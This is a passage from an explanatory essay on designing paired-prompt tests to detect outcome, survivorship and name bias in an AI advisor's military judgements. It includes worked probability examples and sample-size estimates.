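Each altered game was also run only once, so luck may have decided the result, as it can in history. Suppose a bold plan wins 40 percent of the time from a certain position and a cautious plan wins 60 percent. If researchers play each plan once, the bold plan will win and the cautious one lose in 16 percent of comparisons. If they play each plan 100 times, the bold plan will win more often than the cautious one in only about one in 500 comparisons. Lee and colleagues propose such repeated runs as an extension.

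Success in a game may not carry over to war. Freeciv has fixed rules and scripted computer opponents, whereas Giap studied the French camp at Na San and worked out how to take the next one. Tetlock calls the move from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith".

### Three paired tests

Paired prompts can show whether famous victories distort an advisor's judgement. A tester gives the advisor two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compares the answers. Simulated games can't show this distortion, because they have no famous victories like Cannae. Three pairs of prompts would cover the main errors.

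| Difference between the versions | What a sound advisor should do | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The same decision succeeds or fails | Judge the decision the same way, and change its estimate for the next attempt only as much as the evidence justifies | Nakayashiki's, with software tools |
| Comparable failures are present or absent | Avoid treating selected successes as a success rate, and use the full rate when it is available | Malberg and colleagues', with management questions |
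| Famous names are present or absent, with the same causes | Give the same estimate | Gilovich's, with students |

Nakayashiki's experiment is a true reversed-outcome test, but the other two only approximate one. Malberg and colleagues varied one summary figure instead of adding cases, and Gilovich's subjects were people. None of the three tested an AI advisor on military plans.

An advisor may give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester needs many pairs. If the difference within a pair typically varies by about 10 percentage points by chance, she needs about 200 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points, or about 30 pairs for an effect of 5 points.

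### How much a reversed outcome should matter

Outcomes carry information, so an advisor that changes its answer when the outcome is reversed is not necessarily biased. The tester should ask separately whether the decision was sound and how likely the plan is to work next time.

The outcome should not affect the verdict on a decision if the case describes everything the commander knew, but if the case leaves something out, the outcome is evidence about what is missing. Suppose half of all decisions that fit the description are sound, and that sound decisions succeed 60 percent of the time and unsound ones 40 percent. A success then raises the probability that the decision was sound to 60 percent, and a failure lowers it to 40 percent. A 20-point gap between the two verdicts would be rational, so a tester has to describe the case fully to detect outcome bias.

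The plan's chance of success next time should change a little even when the description is complete, because each attempt adds one case to the record. Suppose the advisor's earlier knowledge is worth n comparable cases with a success rate of p. The new estimate is

after a success: (np + 1) / (n + 1)

after a failure: np / (n + 1)

The two estimates differ by 1/(n + 1), whatever the original success rate. Reversing the outcome should move the estimate by 20 percentage points with four earlier cases, 5 points with 19, and 1 point with 99.

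The change can be much larger if the next battle is against the same enemy. In the example of the exhausted or rested enemy, the commander's victory raised the cautious plan's chance of success from 75 to 85 percent. If she had lost, the chance that the enemy was exhausted would have fallen to 12.5 percent, and the plan's chance of success would have fallen to 60 percent. A 25-point gap between the two versions is therefore rational if the enemy's condition stays the same overnight. The prompt has to specify whether the advice is for the same enemy or a different one.

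A tester who doesn't know the true chances can still check whether the advisor's estimates are consistent. The estimate before the battle should equal the average of the estimates after victory and defeat, weighted by how likely each result was. The commander's bold attack had a 60 percent chance of winning, so the estimate before the battle should be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75 percent. An advisor that raised its estimate from 75 to 85 percent after a victory but left it at 75 after a defeat would fail this check. Lee and colleagues suggest similar checks as future work for their simulated games.

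### Adding failures and removing names

A large drop in the advisor's estimate when a tester adds failures can be a bad sign. Suppose the advisor starts by estimating that envelopments succeed 50 percent of the time, based on knowledge equivalent to four cases. The tester then describes eight successful envelopments and explains that they come from a collection of successes only. These cases don't show how often envelopments fail, so a sound advisor should stay near 50 percent.

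In the other version, the tester adds the 12 comparable failures, which makes the list complete. The estimate should now be (2 + 8) / (4 + 20), or 42 percent. An advisor that mistook the eight successes for a representative sample would have started at (2 + 8) / (4 + 8), or 83 percent, and would now also give 42 percent. Both advisors give the right answer once they have the failures, so the tester can detect the survivorship bias only in the first version. The tester should also add irrelevant failures, such as naval blockades that collapsed, which should leave the estimate almost unchanged.

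The tester can give the advisor two versions of the officer's own plan, changing only the label. One version calls the plan a double envelopment and the other calls it a second Cannae. If the forces and terrain are the same, the estimates should be too. Removing names from a real battle would not make a fair pair, because an advisor that recognised the battle would have good reason to change its estimate. The officer's plan avoids this problem because nobody knows its outcome.

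She should then keep each label and change a cause. In the earlier example of 100 outnumbered commanders, envelopments succeeded 80 percent of the time with a faster force and 10 percent without one. The advisor's estimate should drop sharply when she removes the faster force, whichever label the prompt uses. This step would catch an advisor that rated every plan at 56 percent, which would pass the test of names because its answer never changes.
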